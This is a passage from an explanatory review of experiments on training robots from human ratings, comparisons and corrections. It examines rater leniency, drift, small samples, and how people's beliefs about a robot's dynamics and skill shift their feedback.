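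The study may understate what ratings can do, because two grades may be too few. In a separate test, one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips on scales with two to eight grades, with three training runs for each scale. Scales with three to seven grades gave better results than scales with two or eight. The user study did not test whether people new to the task could use five or six grades as consistently.

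### One failed run

One Cheetah participant's ratings produced a robot with a final reward below −10. Every other run ended above zero, usually above 20. White and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have understood the task. But the run trained on this person's comparisons succeeded, so a misunderstanding explains the failure only if it affected the rating half of the session and not the comparison half. The person may also have used the two grades in an unhelpful way, or the training may have gone wrong by chance. Each person's ratings trained only one robot, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

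White and colleagues then argued that averaging only the people who did reasonably well might be more meaningful, and plotted the results for the top three of the seven participants on each task. In these plots, ratings consistently did better than comparisons.

This analysis is weak evidence because it selects people by the outcome it is meant to measure. If the top three people were chosen separately for each method, the analysis also favours the method with more variable results. For example, suppose two methods both average a reward of 50, but individual results have a standard deviation of 10 for one and 20 for the other. The best three of seven results would average about 58 for the first and 66 for the second, although neither method is better overall. On Cheetah, the ratings produced the most extreme result.

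Leaving out the failure also hides a risk that would matter to a buyer of a household robot, because one failure among seven people is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to 58%.

One of the researchers also trained the running and swimming robots, and did better than the non-experts with both ratings and comparisons. That person knew the tasks and the software, and had a reason to concentrate. Each of these results comes from a single run, so it is unclear how large the advantage is or what caused it. Still, the results suggest that methods tested only by their inventors may work less well for other people.

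White and colleagues also helped the non-experts by showing them sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour before they started. This left participants less room for false beliefs about what the robot could do than a new owner of a robot vacuum cleaner would have.

### Eight people who chose their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4, which uses only the order of the grades, with eight people. Seven rated a simulated arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged robot hopping forward. The raters didn't have to demonstrate anything, but they were not typical members of the public, since seven of the eight had expertise in computing or artificial intelligence, including three in reinforcement learning.

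Participants rated 159 clips of the arm or 115 of the hopper, and the researchers drew 100 of each person's ratings at random for training. People chose how many grades to use and could add a lower grade if a clip was worse than any they had seen before. They could also replay or skip clips.

The raters used between 4 and 12 grades and spread the clips unevenly across them. Some put only one clip in a grade, and a mistake in such a grade harms R4 the most.

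People also often gave different grades to clips with similar returns under the task's standard reward function. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences which that function leaves out, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern. Asking people to rate some clips twice would help to tell the two apart, since stable preferences should lead to similar grades both times. If the differences do reflect real preferences, the study has a problem, because it scored the trained robots with a reward function that doesn't quite match what the raters wanted.

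For each person, the researchers trained five reward functions with R4 and five with the older method of White and colleagues, then trained a robot on each. This makes it less likely that one unlucky training run decides a person's result. The average final returns were:

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching (closer to zero is better) | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopping | 1,410 | 724 |

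Both differences were statistically significant. Because both methods learned from the same people's ratings, the result supports R4's way of using ratings. It doesn't show whether ratings work better than comparisons or demonstrations.

R4 did slightly better with simulated ratings than with human ones. Kharyal and colleagues call the gap small and take it as evidence that the method can cope with human variability. On the reaching task, R4 scored −27.7 with human ratings and −19.9 with simulated ratings in their main experiment. That difference is a little under half the gap between the two methods in the table, though the comparison is rough because the main experiment used a different selection of clips.

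The instructions may partly explain why human ratings worked so well. Kharyal and colleagues told people that a hopping clip was worst if the robot fell immediately, better if it stood briefly before falling, better still if it hopped once, and best if it hopped several times. The task's own reward function would rank most clips in much the same way. The study therefore shows that people can apply a standard they have been given well enough to train a robot. It is weaker evidence that ratings can reveal a preference nobody has put into words, such as how many minutes a scratch is worth.

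Participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest). The researchers added this survey after the first three people had finished, so at most five people answered it. The averages for individual questions are consistent with seven completed forms, which suggests that some people filled in one for each task. Participants gave only ratings, so the score shows that rating felt easy but not that it felt easier than other kinds of feedback. The study by White and colleagues provides better evidence for that comparison because all of its participants tried both ratings and comparisons.

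### Praising a robot that fails

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) describes another of Knox and Stone's experiments, in which 17% of participants kept giving a Tetris program positive feedback even though it played terribly.

A learner that treats each piece of praise as a reward can get trapped in a loop. Suppose a user praises a robot vacuum as it circles the kitchen, and the praise averages 0.2 per step. Docking is worth 5 and ends the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever has a return of 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20, which is more than the 5 for docking, so the vacuum never docks.

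General leniency distorts ratings of whole runs less, because adding two points to every run leaves the differences between runs unchanged. Leniency towards failed runs alone does more harm. If failed runs deserve 2 and successful runs 8, but the rater gives the failed runs 6, the gap between them shrinks from six points to two. The learner may then accept a much higher risk of failure to save a few minutes.

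Eggers and colleagues also ran a small study with a physical robot that had to pick up a soft toy and put it in a marked place. Fourteen people watched recordings of the robot, half showing successes and half showing clear failures, and pressed one key for praise and another for criticism as each recording played. In one set of recordings the robot had a plain face, and in the other it had a cuter face with larger, lower eyes.

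People gave more praise than criticism, with an average ratio of 1.7 to 1 for the plain face and 2.7 to 1 for the cute one. The difference between the faces could be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.061). The extra praise may be accurate, because people were judging moments, and an attempt that fails can still include a good approach and a firm grip. But some participants encouraged the robot, and one remarked that it "is trying his best". If people reward effort when they score a whole run, their ratings will overstate how much they like the result.

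As a remedy, Eggers and colleagues modified TAMER, Knox and Stone's method for learning from key presses, so that it randomly changes some of the praise from overly kind trainers into criticism. The program identifies these trainers by comparing their feedback with the task's true reward function, which a robot learning from ratings doesn't have. A more practical test would be to include a few runs that almost everyone would call failures and see how the person scores them.

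### Tiredness and changing standards

White and colleagues say limited attention and fatigue are likely sources of inconsistent ratings, but leave measuring them to future work. Their participants could easily have tired, since 14 ratings a minute comes to about 420 in half an hour. Neither this study nor the one by Kharyal and colleagues reports whether people's standards changed during a session.

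Kharyal and colleagues let people extend their rating scale, but this doesn't help when someone becomes stricter without noticing. MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog experiment shows that earlier behaviour can strongly affect a rating, but people in that experiment rated single steps over three short attempts, not hundreds of clips.

Having people rate some early clips again would measure drift. At the speed in the study by White and colleagues, rating 20 clips again would take about a minute and a half. The scatter between the first and second ratings would also show how large the random error is.

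### What a handful of raters can reveal

In the R4 study, Kharyal and colleagues trained on 1,300 ratings from only eight people. Collecting more ratings from each person does not show how much people differ or how common a particular habit is. If 17% of people keep praising a failing robot, a study of seven people has a 27% chance of including no one who does this. With 20 people the chance is about 2%, but White and colleagues divided their 20 among three tasks.

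When seven people each try two methods, a standard test has about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 1.3 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of the differences between each person's two results. R4's advantage over the older method was large enough to detect with six or seven people. A smaller difference would probably be missed, so the similar results for ratings and comparisons on Cheetah are not good evidence that the two work equally well.

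Neither study can provide much evidence about errors that most people share, such as overrating fast but clumsy movements, because if the raters agreed on a mistake, it would look like a preference.

### Ratings on physical robots

Researchers have also trained physical robots on people's ratings. Daniel and colleagues' grasping experiment, which needed at most 27 ratings per trial, was an early example. In 2020, Cabi and colleagues introduced reward sketching, which Kharyal and colleagues describe as a way for people to give a continuous signal of the robot's progress towards a goal. Unlike a single score, a sketch shows where an attempt started to go wrong, but the person has to judge every moment.

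Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, compared a person's judgements with those of two AI models on a real robot arm. The arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations and then improved through reinforcement learning on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. In one condition, a person rated each whole attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. In the other two, an AI model scored a video of each attempt from 1 to 5. One model was RoboReward 8B, which the researchers had trained for this purpose, and the other was Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5.

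Training lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so the person had to judge at least 86 attempts for each task. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving the monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's labels clearly worked, but their lead over RoboReward 8B is less certain. They led to 15 successes in 20 trials, compared with 10 for RoboReward 8B, and a gap that large arises by chance fairly often (p = 0.19). The trials also measure only how reliable the trained arm is, not how much the result would change if the training were repeated with another person.

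The Google model made some errors that a person would easily avoid. It rated one attempt to open a drawer 5 out of 5 when the drawer was still closed. A person could judge these attempts easily because anyone could understand the goal, success was visible at the end, and raters needed to know little about what the arm could do. A rater would find it much harder to decide whether a vacuum was right to skip a room.

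The person's success also shows that a coarse scale can be enough when the labels are accurate. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that a learned model trained robots better when it predicted progress than when it predicted only success or failure. But correct success labels worked slightly better than either kind of predicted progress. The two-grade version therefore did worse because it was harder for the model to learn, not because two grades gave the robot too little information.

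### Thousands of scored robot videos

RoboArena, a project for testing general-purpose robot policies, has produced one of the larger collections of human scores. Its evaluators run policies on a standard robot arm, write their own task instructions, and score each attempt from 0 to 100 for how much of the task the robot completed. Lee and colleagues used 9,337 of these attempts for training and testing. The evaluators were running robot experiments, so they probably knew far more about robots than a typical household user.

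Each attempt has only one score, so we can't calculate how closely two evaluators would agree. This makes the accuracy of models trained on the scores hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues converted the scores to a five-point scale and tested their models on 1,000 attempts. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.77 points on average, while GPT-5 mini, the best of the general-purpose models overall, was off by 0.86. If two people watching the same video typically differ by 0.8 points, RoboReward 8B is already about as close to an evaluator as another person would be, but if they typically differ by 0.2, its error is nearly four times as large as the difference between them.

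The rest of the test set relies less on human judgement. Most of the original videos showed successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues used AI models to create failures by either changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. An AI model then checked the proposed scores.

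One person reviewed each test example and accepted or rejected the score, and the researchers threw out every rejected example. The reviewer saw the proposed score and the AI model's reasons for it before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. Throwing out the rejected examples removed many wrong scores, but probably also borderline cases on which people would disagree. The final set of 2,831 examples therefore probably makes scoring look more clear-cut than it is.

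A model whose human scores all came from one type of robot did not generalize well in this test. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller model on RoboArena scores and successful demonstrations, without the artificial failures. It did as well as the full version on RoboArena attempts, with an error of 0.80 against 0.81, but on the whole benchmark its error was 1.45, against 0.85 for the full version. Some of that difference may arise because the benchmark contains the same kinds of artificial failure as the full training set.

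### Turning scores into comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used RoboArena's scores differently in *Robometer*. Their reward model learned from more than a million recordings, about 1% of them directly from RoboArena. They argue that absolute progress scores are ambiguous when a robot fails, because it may make progress and then undo it. For example, an evaluator might give a robot credit for picking up a cup that it later dropped, although the final image shows the cup back on the table.

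Liang and colleagues paired attempts at the same task and trained the model to prefer the one with the higher RoboArena score. In one appendix, they write that they used the scores only in this way. In another, they describe also training the model to predict the scores themselves, so it is unclear how much the numerical scores contributed.

Turning scores into comparisons discards how much better one attempt scored than the other. It removes the effect of some raters being stricter than others, but only when the same person scored both attempts. RoboArena's evaluators write their own instructions, so two attempts with the same instruction may often have the same evaluator, but different evaluators could also write identical instructions.

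Liang and colleagues found that training on comparisons made their model better at ranking failed, mediocre and successful attempts in recordings from robots and rooms outside the training data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship, a version that learned only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64. The researchers generated most of the comparisons automatically, for example by playing part of a successful video backwards, so this result does not show that people compare more accurately than they rate.

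### Progress is not the same as preference

The scores in these large collections measure how much of an instruction the robot carried out, which is narrower than how much a person liked the result. On the five-point scale that Lee and colleagues used, for example, a 5 means the final state meets every requirement of the instruction, a 4 means it misses one minor requirement, and a 1 means nothing relevant to the task has changed. The scale does not measure how long the robot took.

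Suppose the household with the scratched furniture had told its vacuum to clean the floor, and all four runs left the floor clean. Each run would get a 5, whether it took 4 minutes or 14 and whether it left three scratches or none. If the household added "without scratching anything" to the instruction, the runs with scratches would lose points. But the scores still wouldn't depend on time, so no number of them would be enough to learn that the household considers one scratch as bad as five extra minutes.

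## Experiments that change what people believe about a robot

Three experiments have tried to give people different beliefs about the same behaviour and see whether their feedback changes. Only the first collected ratings, and it has the weakest design.

### Two robots deliver coffee

Gong and Zhang varied a robot's appearance to change what people believed about it. They recruited 40 people through the paid-task website Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate a robot that delivers coffee. When it rains, the robot has to choose between getting wet and carrying an umbrella, which risks a spill. Twenty people saw a humanoid robot and twenty saw a wheeled one. Both robots made the same seven deliveries, which varied in the weather (sunny or rainy), whether the robot carried the umbrella, and whether the coffee spilled.

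Before showing people any deliveries, Gong and Zhang asked them to answer two questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average answers.

| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill when the robot uses an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People expected the umbrella to cause more spills for the humanoid than for the wheeled robot, but Gong and Zhang had made the humanoid less likely to spill.

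However, the humanoid group also cared more about the robot getting wet, so the two groups differed in what they wanted as well as in what they believed. The humanoid group gave low ratings when the robot went through the rain without an umbrella. Their belief that an umbrella would cause spills can't explain this, because it should have made them more forgiving when the robot left the umbrella behind. The low ratings most likely came from their greater concern about wetness.

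The humanoid group also gave low ratings when the robot carried an umbrella on a sunny day. This is better evidence for an effect of belief, since on a dry day the umbrella only adds a risk of spilling. But people may also have thought a humanoid with an umbrella looked silly in the sunshine. Gong and Zhang also do not report average ratings for individual deliveries.

The sample was small too. Gong and Zhang removed 16 of the 40 people, who didn't give the lowest rating to a delivery made up of random actions or who finished in under three minutes. That left 12 in each group. The belief answers add up to 43 points in the humanoid group and 35 in the other, so if one person in the humanoid group had answered one point lower, the p-value would probably have risen above 0.05. A standard correction for asking two questions would require p-values below 0.025, and neither was that low. Gong and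 Zhang also don't mention assigning people to the two robots at random.

They then ran GeReL, their method for estimating preferences and beliefs together, on each person's ratings. It inferred that the humanoid group expected more spills and cared more about wetness, which matches what people had said. GeReL−, the version that assumes people know the true dynamics, inferred that the humanoid group cared less about wetness.

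This example uses invented numbers to show how the reversal can happen. As in the earlier umbrella example, the penalty for a spill is 4, and the ratings depend on the penalty for getting wet minus four times the believed chance of a spill.

| | Humanoid group | Wheeled group |
|---|---|---|
| True cost of getting wet | 4 | 2 |
| Believed chance of a spill | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Difference that the ratings reveal | 1.6 | 0.8 |
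| True chance of a spill | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cost of getting wet inferred from the true chance | 2.0 | 3.2 |

A learner that uses the true chances concludes that the wheeled group cares more about wetness, although the humanoid group cares twice as much.

GeReL's success is encouraging but not very strong evidence. It got two orderings right, which would happen by guessing one time in four. It also had only seven ratings per person for a task whose six yes-or-no features allow up to 64 states, so its prior assumptions probably influenced the estimates a lot.

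### Telling people that the ground is slippery

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) changed beliefs more directly in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. Their experiment is much larger and better controlled than the coffee experiment, which Zhang also worked on. The 211 participants helped plan routes for Elfie, a cartoon elf who stands in for the robot and wants to reach a cookie without falling off a cliff. The belief concerned the ground she walked on.

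The researchers randomly assigned each person to maps covered in either dry grass or ice. Everyone rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two sample routes and planned a route of their own. The researchers then randomly chose half of the people to read that the ground was stable and that "cliff edges are completely safe". The other half read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs, so Elfie might fall if she walked along an edge.

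People again rated the chance of a slip, then gave three kinds of feedback on Elfie's plans. They chose the better of two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and interrupted a route by placing obstacles that made Elfie plan again. Shaheen and colleagues scored all three by how closely the resulting routes resembled the best routes for slippery ground rather than those for stable ground, so a higher score means more cautious feedback.

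Elfie never carried out a plan, so nobody could learn from watching her slip or stay upright. The goal was also the same for everyone. People who failed a comprehension test were excluded before they read about the ground, so this could not make the two groups differ.

### Splitting the effect in two

The researchers wanted to know whether the text changed feedback by changing beliefs, and not in some other way. They used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that does not. Leaving out the adjustments for people's earlier answers, it fits two equations:

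$$M = aX + \ldots, \qquad Y = bM + c'X + \ldots$$

Here $X$ is 1 for people who read that the ground was safe and 0 for the others, $M$ is each person's rating of how likely a slip near the edge was, and $Y$ is how cautious their feedback was. The product $ab$ is the indirect effect of $X$ on $Y$ through belief, and $c'$ is the direct effect. $M$ and $Y$ are in standard deviations.

| Pictures | $a$ | $b$ | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Direct effect |
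|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −1.326 | 0.448 | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.475 |
| Ice | −0.918 | 0.356 | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) | −0.662 |

With grass, the safe text lowered the slip rating by 1.326 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of lower perceived risk went with feedback that was 0.448 standard deviations less cautious. The indirect effect is the product of these two numbers. Both intervals exclude zero. The indirect effect looks larger with grass than with ice, but the difference could be due to chance.

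The indirect and direct effects add up to about one standard deviation in each setting (−1.07 and −0.99). This total is the experiment's most secure result because it depends only on which text people happened to read.

The division into two parts is less certain, because the researchers randomly assigned the text but not the beliefs. A timid person might both rate a slip as more likely and choose longer routes, which would make $b$ too large. Shaheen and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for each person's earlier slip ratings and planned route, but they can't have removed all such differences between people.

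An imprecise measure of belief has the opposite effect. People reported their belief with one answer on a five-point scale, which is bound to be noisy. If the text affects feedback only through belief, and a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in slip ratings among people who read the same text reflects real differences in belief, the analysis would attribute only a share $\rho$ of the total effect to belief and report the rest as a direct effect. The indirect effect is 56% of the total with grass, as it would be in this case if $\rho$ were 0.56, and 33% with ice.

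The direct effects could also be real. Shaheen and colleagues described the ground instead of telling people which route to choose, so that people would not simply follow orders. But one text began with "BE CAREFUL!" and the other with "Relax", which sound a lot like orders. The warning may also have made people care more about falling, which would be a change in what they wanted.

### What the elf experiment leaves out

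The researchers found no significant difference among the three kinds of feedback, none of which were ratings. This makes it more plausible that ratings would behave similarly, though they could still be an exception.

A bigger obstacle is that people saw only Elfie's plans and never saw them carried out. They had to imagine what would happen next, so their beliefs had the greatest possible influence. A rater who watches the vacuum clean a room without getting stuck has less to imagine.

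The two texts also described opposite extremes, but real misunderstandings may be subtler. Nearly all participants had ties to Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. About 71% had little or no familiarity with AI or reinforcement learning, so they resembled non-expert raters in that respect.

Shaheen and colleagues measured changes in feedback but did not infer a reward function from it. Their settings suggest how large the error from such an inference could be. To calculate the cautious routes, they gave each step a reward of −1 and each fall a reward of −100, with a one-in-three chance of slipping on a tile beside a hole. Ignoring discounting, crossing one such tile lowers the expected reward by about 33, so a person who believes the warning should accept a detour of more than 30 steps to avoid it. A learner that models the ground as stable can fit that detour only by adding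 a large penalty for edges or by giving extra steps a penalty near zero. Either way, the robot would take needlessly long routes on dry ground.

### A video of safe or unsafe driving

Dandekar and colleagues' theory centres on how well people believe the robot will perform after training. To test the effect of this belief, they showed one group a video of safe driving and another a video of unsafe driving, then collected comparisons from both groups and a control group. They started with 259 people and analysed 46 in each group.

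The safe-video and unsafe-video groups answered differently (p = 0.015), but neither differed detectably from the control group. Cliff's delta between the two video groups was 0.31, which researchers usually call small. It means that if you pick one person at random from each video group, the person from the higher-scoring group is 31 percentage points more likely to have the higher score than the lower one. Without ties, the probabilities are 65.5% and 34.5%.

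The lack of a difference from the control group is not surprising. If the control group's beliefs were halfway between those of the other two groups, each video would have shifted answers by only half the difference between those two groups. With 46 people per group, the chance of detecting a shift that small is roughly one in four. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of the videos, but it also doesn't show whether the safe video, the unsafe one or both changed people's answers.

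A more serious concern is that Dandekar and colleagues kept only the answers in which people were extremely confident. People reported their confidence after seeing the video, so the video may have affected which answers were kept. Suppose each group has 100 people, 40 of whom prefer the risky road whichever video they watch. After the safe video, 30 of those 40 are extremely confident, along with 20 of the 60 who prefer the long road. After the unsafe video, the numbers are 15 and 35. Among the extremely confident answers, 60% favour the risky road after the safe video and 30% after the unsafe one, even though neither video changed anyone's preference.

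The belief also concerned the car's skill, not its dynamics. But a car that swerves in a video could have a poor driver or worn tyres, so the unsafe video may have changed viewers' beliefs about both skill and dynamics.

### Weighing the experiments together

The elf experiment is strong evidence that people's feedback depends on what they believe about the dynamics, at least when they judge plans. The driving experiment is weaker evidence that beliefs about skill matter too. The coffee experiment shows that a robot's appearance can give people false beliefs without anyone lying to them, but it can't show that those beliefs changed the ratings.

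The virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues partly fills this gap because it collected numerical scores, though only for single steps. The researchers showed participants examples and told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Scores for the bad and alright dogs differed by about 1.2 standard deviations, so beliefs about a learner can strongly affect numerical feedback. But the participants' beliefs about the dog were true, and they may have been rewarding its improvement rather than misjudging its ability.

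If scores in the driving experiment followed a normal curve, a Cliff's delta of 0.31 would correspond to a little under 0.6 standard deviations. The text about slippery ground changed feedback by about 1 standard deviation. The tasks are too different to compare precisely, but it makes sense that a plain statement about the ground would change people's minds more than a video they had to interpret themselves.

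None of these experiments randomly varied only people's beliefs about the dynamics and then collected ratings of finished runs. Applying the elf result to ratings therefore still requires assuming that people rate a run partly on the choices that produced it. The ratings of the virtual dog make that assumption plausible.

### Telling raters what the robot can't do

Gong and Zhang say the simplest remedy is to inform people about their biases and hope "that it would work". The elf experiment suggests that it can, since a few lines of text changed people's beliefs even when the pictures implied something else, and their feedback changed too. The owner of the vacuum that skips the hardwood living room might therefore score it more fairly after reading "This vacuum gets stuck on slippery floors, so it avoids them."

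The robot's maker first has to know which of its limits people misunderstand. A vague warning that the robot is imperfect might lead people to excuse every failure, including those the robot could have avoided. Asking people a question or two before they start rating, as Gong and Zhang did, would reveal common misunderstandings with little effort. Asking again afterwards would show whether the explanation had worked.

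An explanation can also affect ratings in unintended ways. The direct effects in the elf experiment may mean people treated the text partly as a hint about which answers the researchers wanted. If a company tells raters that its robot struggles on hardwood, some may think they should rate it generously.

Telling people something specific also gives the learner information about what they were thinking about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people guide a real robot arm as it carried a mug. In one condition, the robot named the aspect of the task it was unsure about, such as its distance from a laptop. In another, people watched it carry out what it had learned so far, and in the third they got no guidance. The participants gave demonstrations rather than ratings, and they all already knew the task's four goals, so the experiment tested the effect of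 directing their attention, not of correcting false beliefs.

The new demonstrations improved the learned reward function only when the robot had named the problem. The average change was 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with −0.016 after watching the robot and −0.018 without guidance. But much of that advantage came from the learning algorithm, which gave extra weight to the named aspect on the assumption that people had concentrated on it. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Similarly, if every rater has read that the chance of a spill is 10%, it is more reasonable for a learning algorithm to assume that they believe it.

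### Teaching people to judge what happened

Raters can also learn to judge in a way that depends less on their beliefs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained people to compare routes in a simple delivery game. One group of ten learned to add up the reward along each route, and another ten learned to judge how far each route fell short of the best possible one. A control group of ten received no such training.

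Unlike adding up rewards, judging a shortfall requires an opinion about what else the vehicle could have done. Training people in either rule made their comparisons follow it more closely (p < 0.01 for each). When people trained on one game and then judged routes in another, only the training in adding up rewards still had a significant effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that judging shortfalls was too tiring in a new setting.

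That favours asking raters about results, so an app could ask "How clean is the flat now?" instead of "Did the vacuum do a good job?" But participants in these experiments had learned how the game worked, so they had few false beliefs to overcome. Comparisons that matched a rule more closely also did not always lead to a better reward function. In the first game, learning from the comparisons of people who had practised adding up rewards worked comparatively poorly. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

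### Showing people what the robot normally does

Another way to correct raters' beliefs is to show them typical runs before they begin. Those runs have to include failures at their usual rate, and capturing rare ones takes a lot of footage. A problem that affects one run in 50 has only a 13% chance of appearing in a sample of seven runs.

People may also misinterpret what they see. In the experiment by Merker and colleagues, participants who had watched the robot often failed to identify what it had misunderstood. A user who sees a robot vacuum turn away from a doorway may think its sensors are faulty, when it is avoiding the floor beyond.

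Even an accurate impression of a robot can change how people judge it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. People could push the arm to correct it. The robot was on course to succeed in 75% of its 64 attempts for half of the participants, and in 25% for the other half.

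People corrected the better robot more readily than the worse one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust the better robot and overlook its mistakes. People failed to correct 2.8% of the better robot's mistakes, compared with 11.3% of the worse robot's. They also made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the attempts in which the better robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the worse one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the better robot to a higher standard and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt.

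The worse robot also needed three times as many corrections, which made supervising it harder. Tiredness doesn't seem to be the main explanation, though, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second.

If ratings work the same way, showing people an excellent robot could make them mark it down for small flaws, and a learning algorithm might incorrectly model that strictness as a strong preference. Showing every rater the same runs would at least make their standards more similar.

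### Correcting beliefs without steering answers

Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibrating people's beliefs from manipulating their answers. A company could easily manipulate answers by choosing flattering videos or emphasizing whichever limitation makes its robot look reasonable.

Even a company that only wants a better robot could be tempted to mislead raters, because a false belief gave the best result in one of Dandekar and colleagues' simulations. Settling on an accurate description of the robot before seeing any ratings would rule this out.

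### Beliefs that never meet the evidence

Shaheen and colleagues argue that false beliefs may persist even after people have lived with a robot for a while, because a cautious user might never let the robot try the action that would prove those beliefs wrong. They also cite research on risk which found that people often keep their beliefs despite contradictory evidence.

The umbrella example shows how a false belief can persist. Suppose a user thinks that 60% of umbrella trips end in a spill, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten trips with six spills. The true rate is 10%, and the user would prefer the umbrella if they thought the rate was below 50%. Three trips without a spill would change their preference by lowering their estimate to six in 13, or 46%. But if the user's low ratings stop the robot from using the umbrella after one trip without a spill, the estimate stays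 at six in 11, or 55%, and the robot keeps going out without the umbrella and getting wet.

Excessive optimism is easier to correct. A user who thinks the umbrella never causes spills will encourage the robot to use it, and will eventually see a spill. The false beliefs that remain over time are therefore likely to be mostly pessimistic, and pessimistic beliefs were also the more harmful kind in Dandekar and colleagues' simulations.

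The maker can break this loop by showing a recording of the feared action made elsewhere, such as a hundred umbrella trips in a test building, including any with spills. The robot can also try the action when little is at stake, such as by carrying a cup of water under an umbrella across a tiled floor. Neither method is certain to work, because someone who expects a spill may attribute every trip without one to luck.
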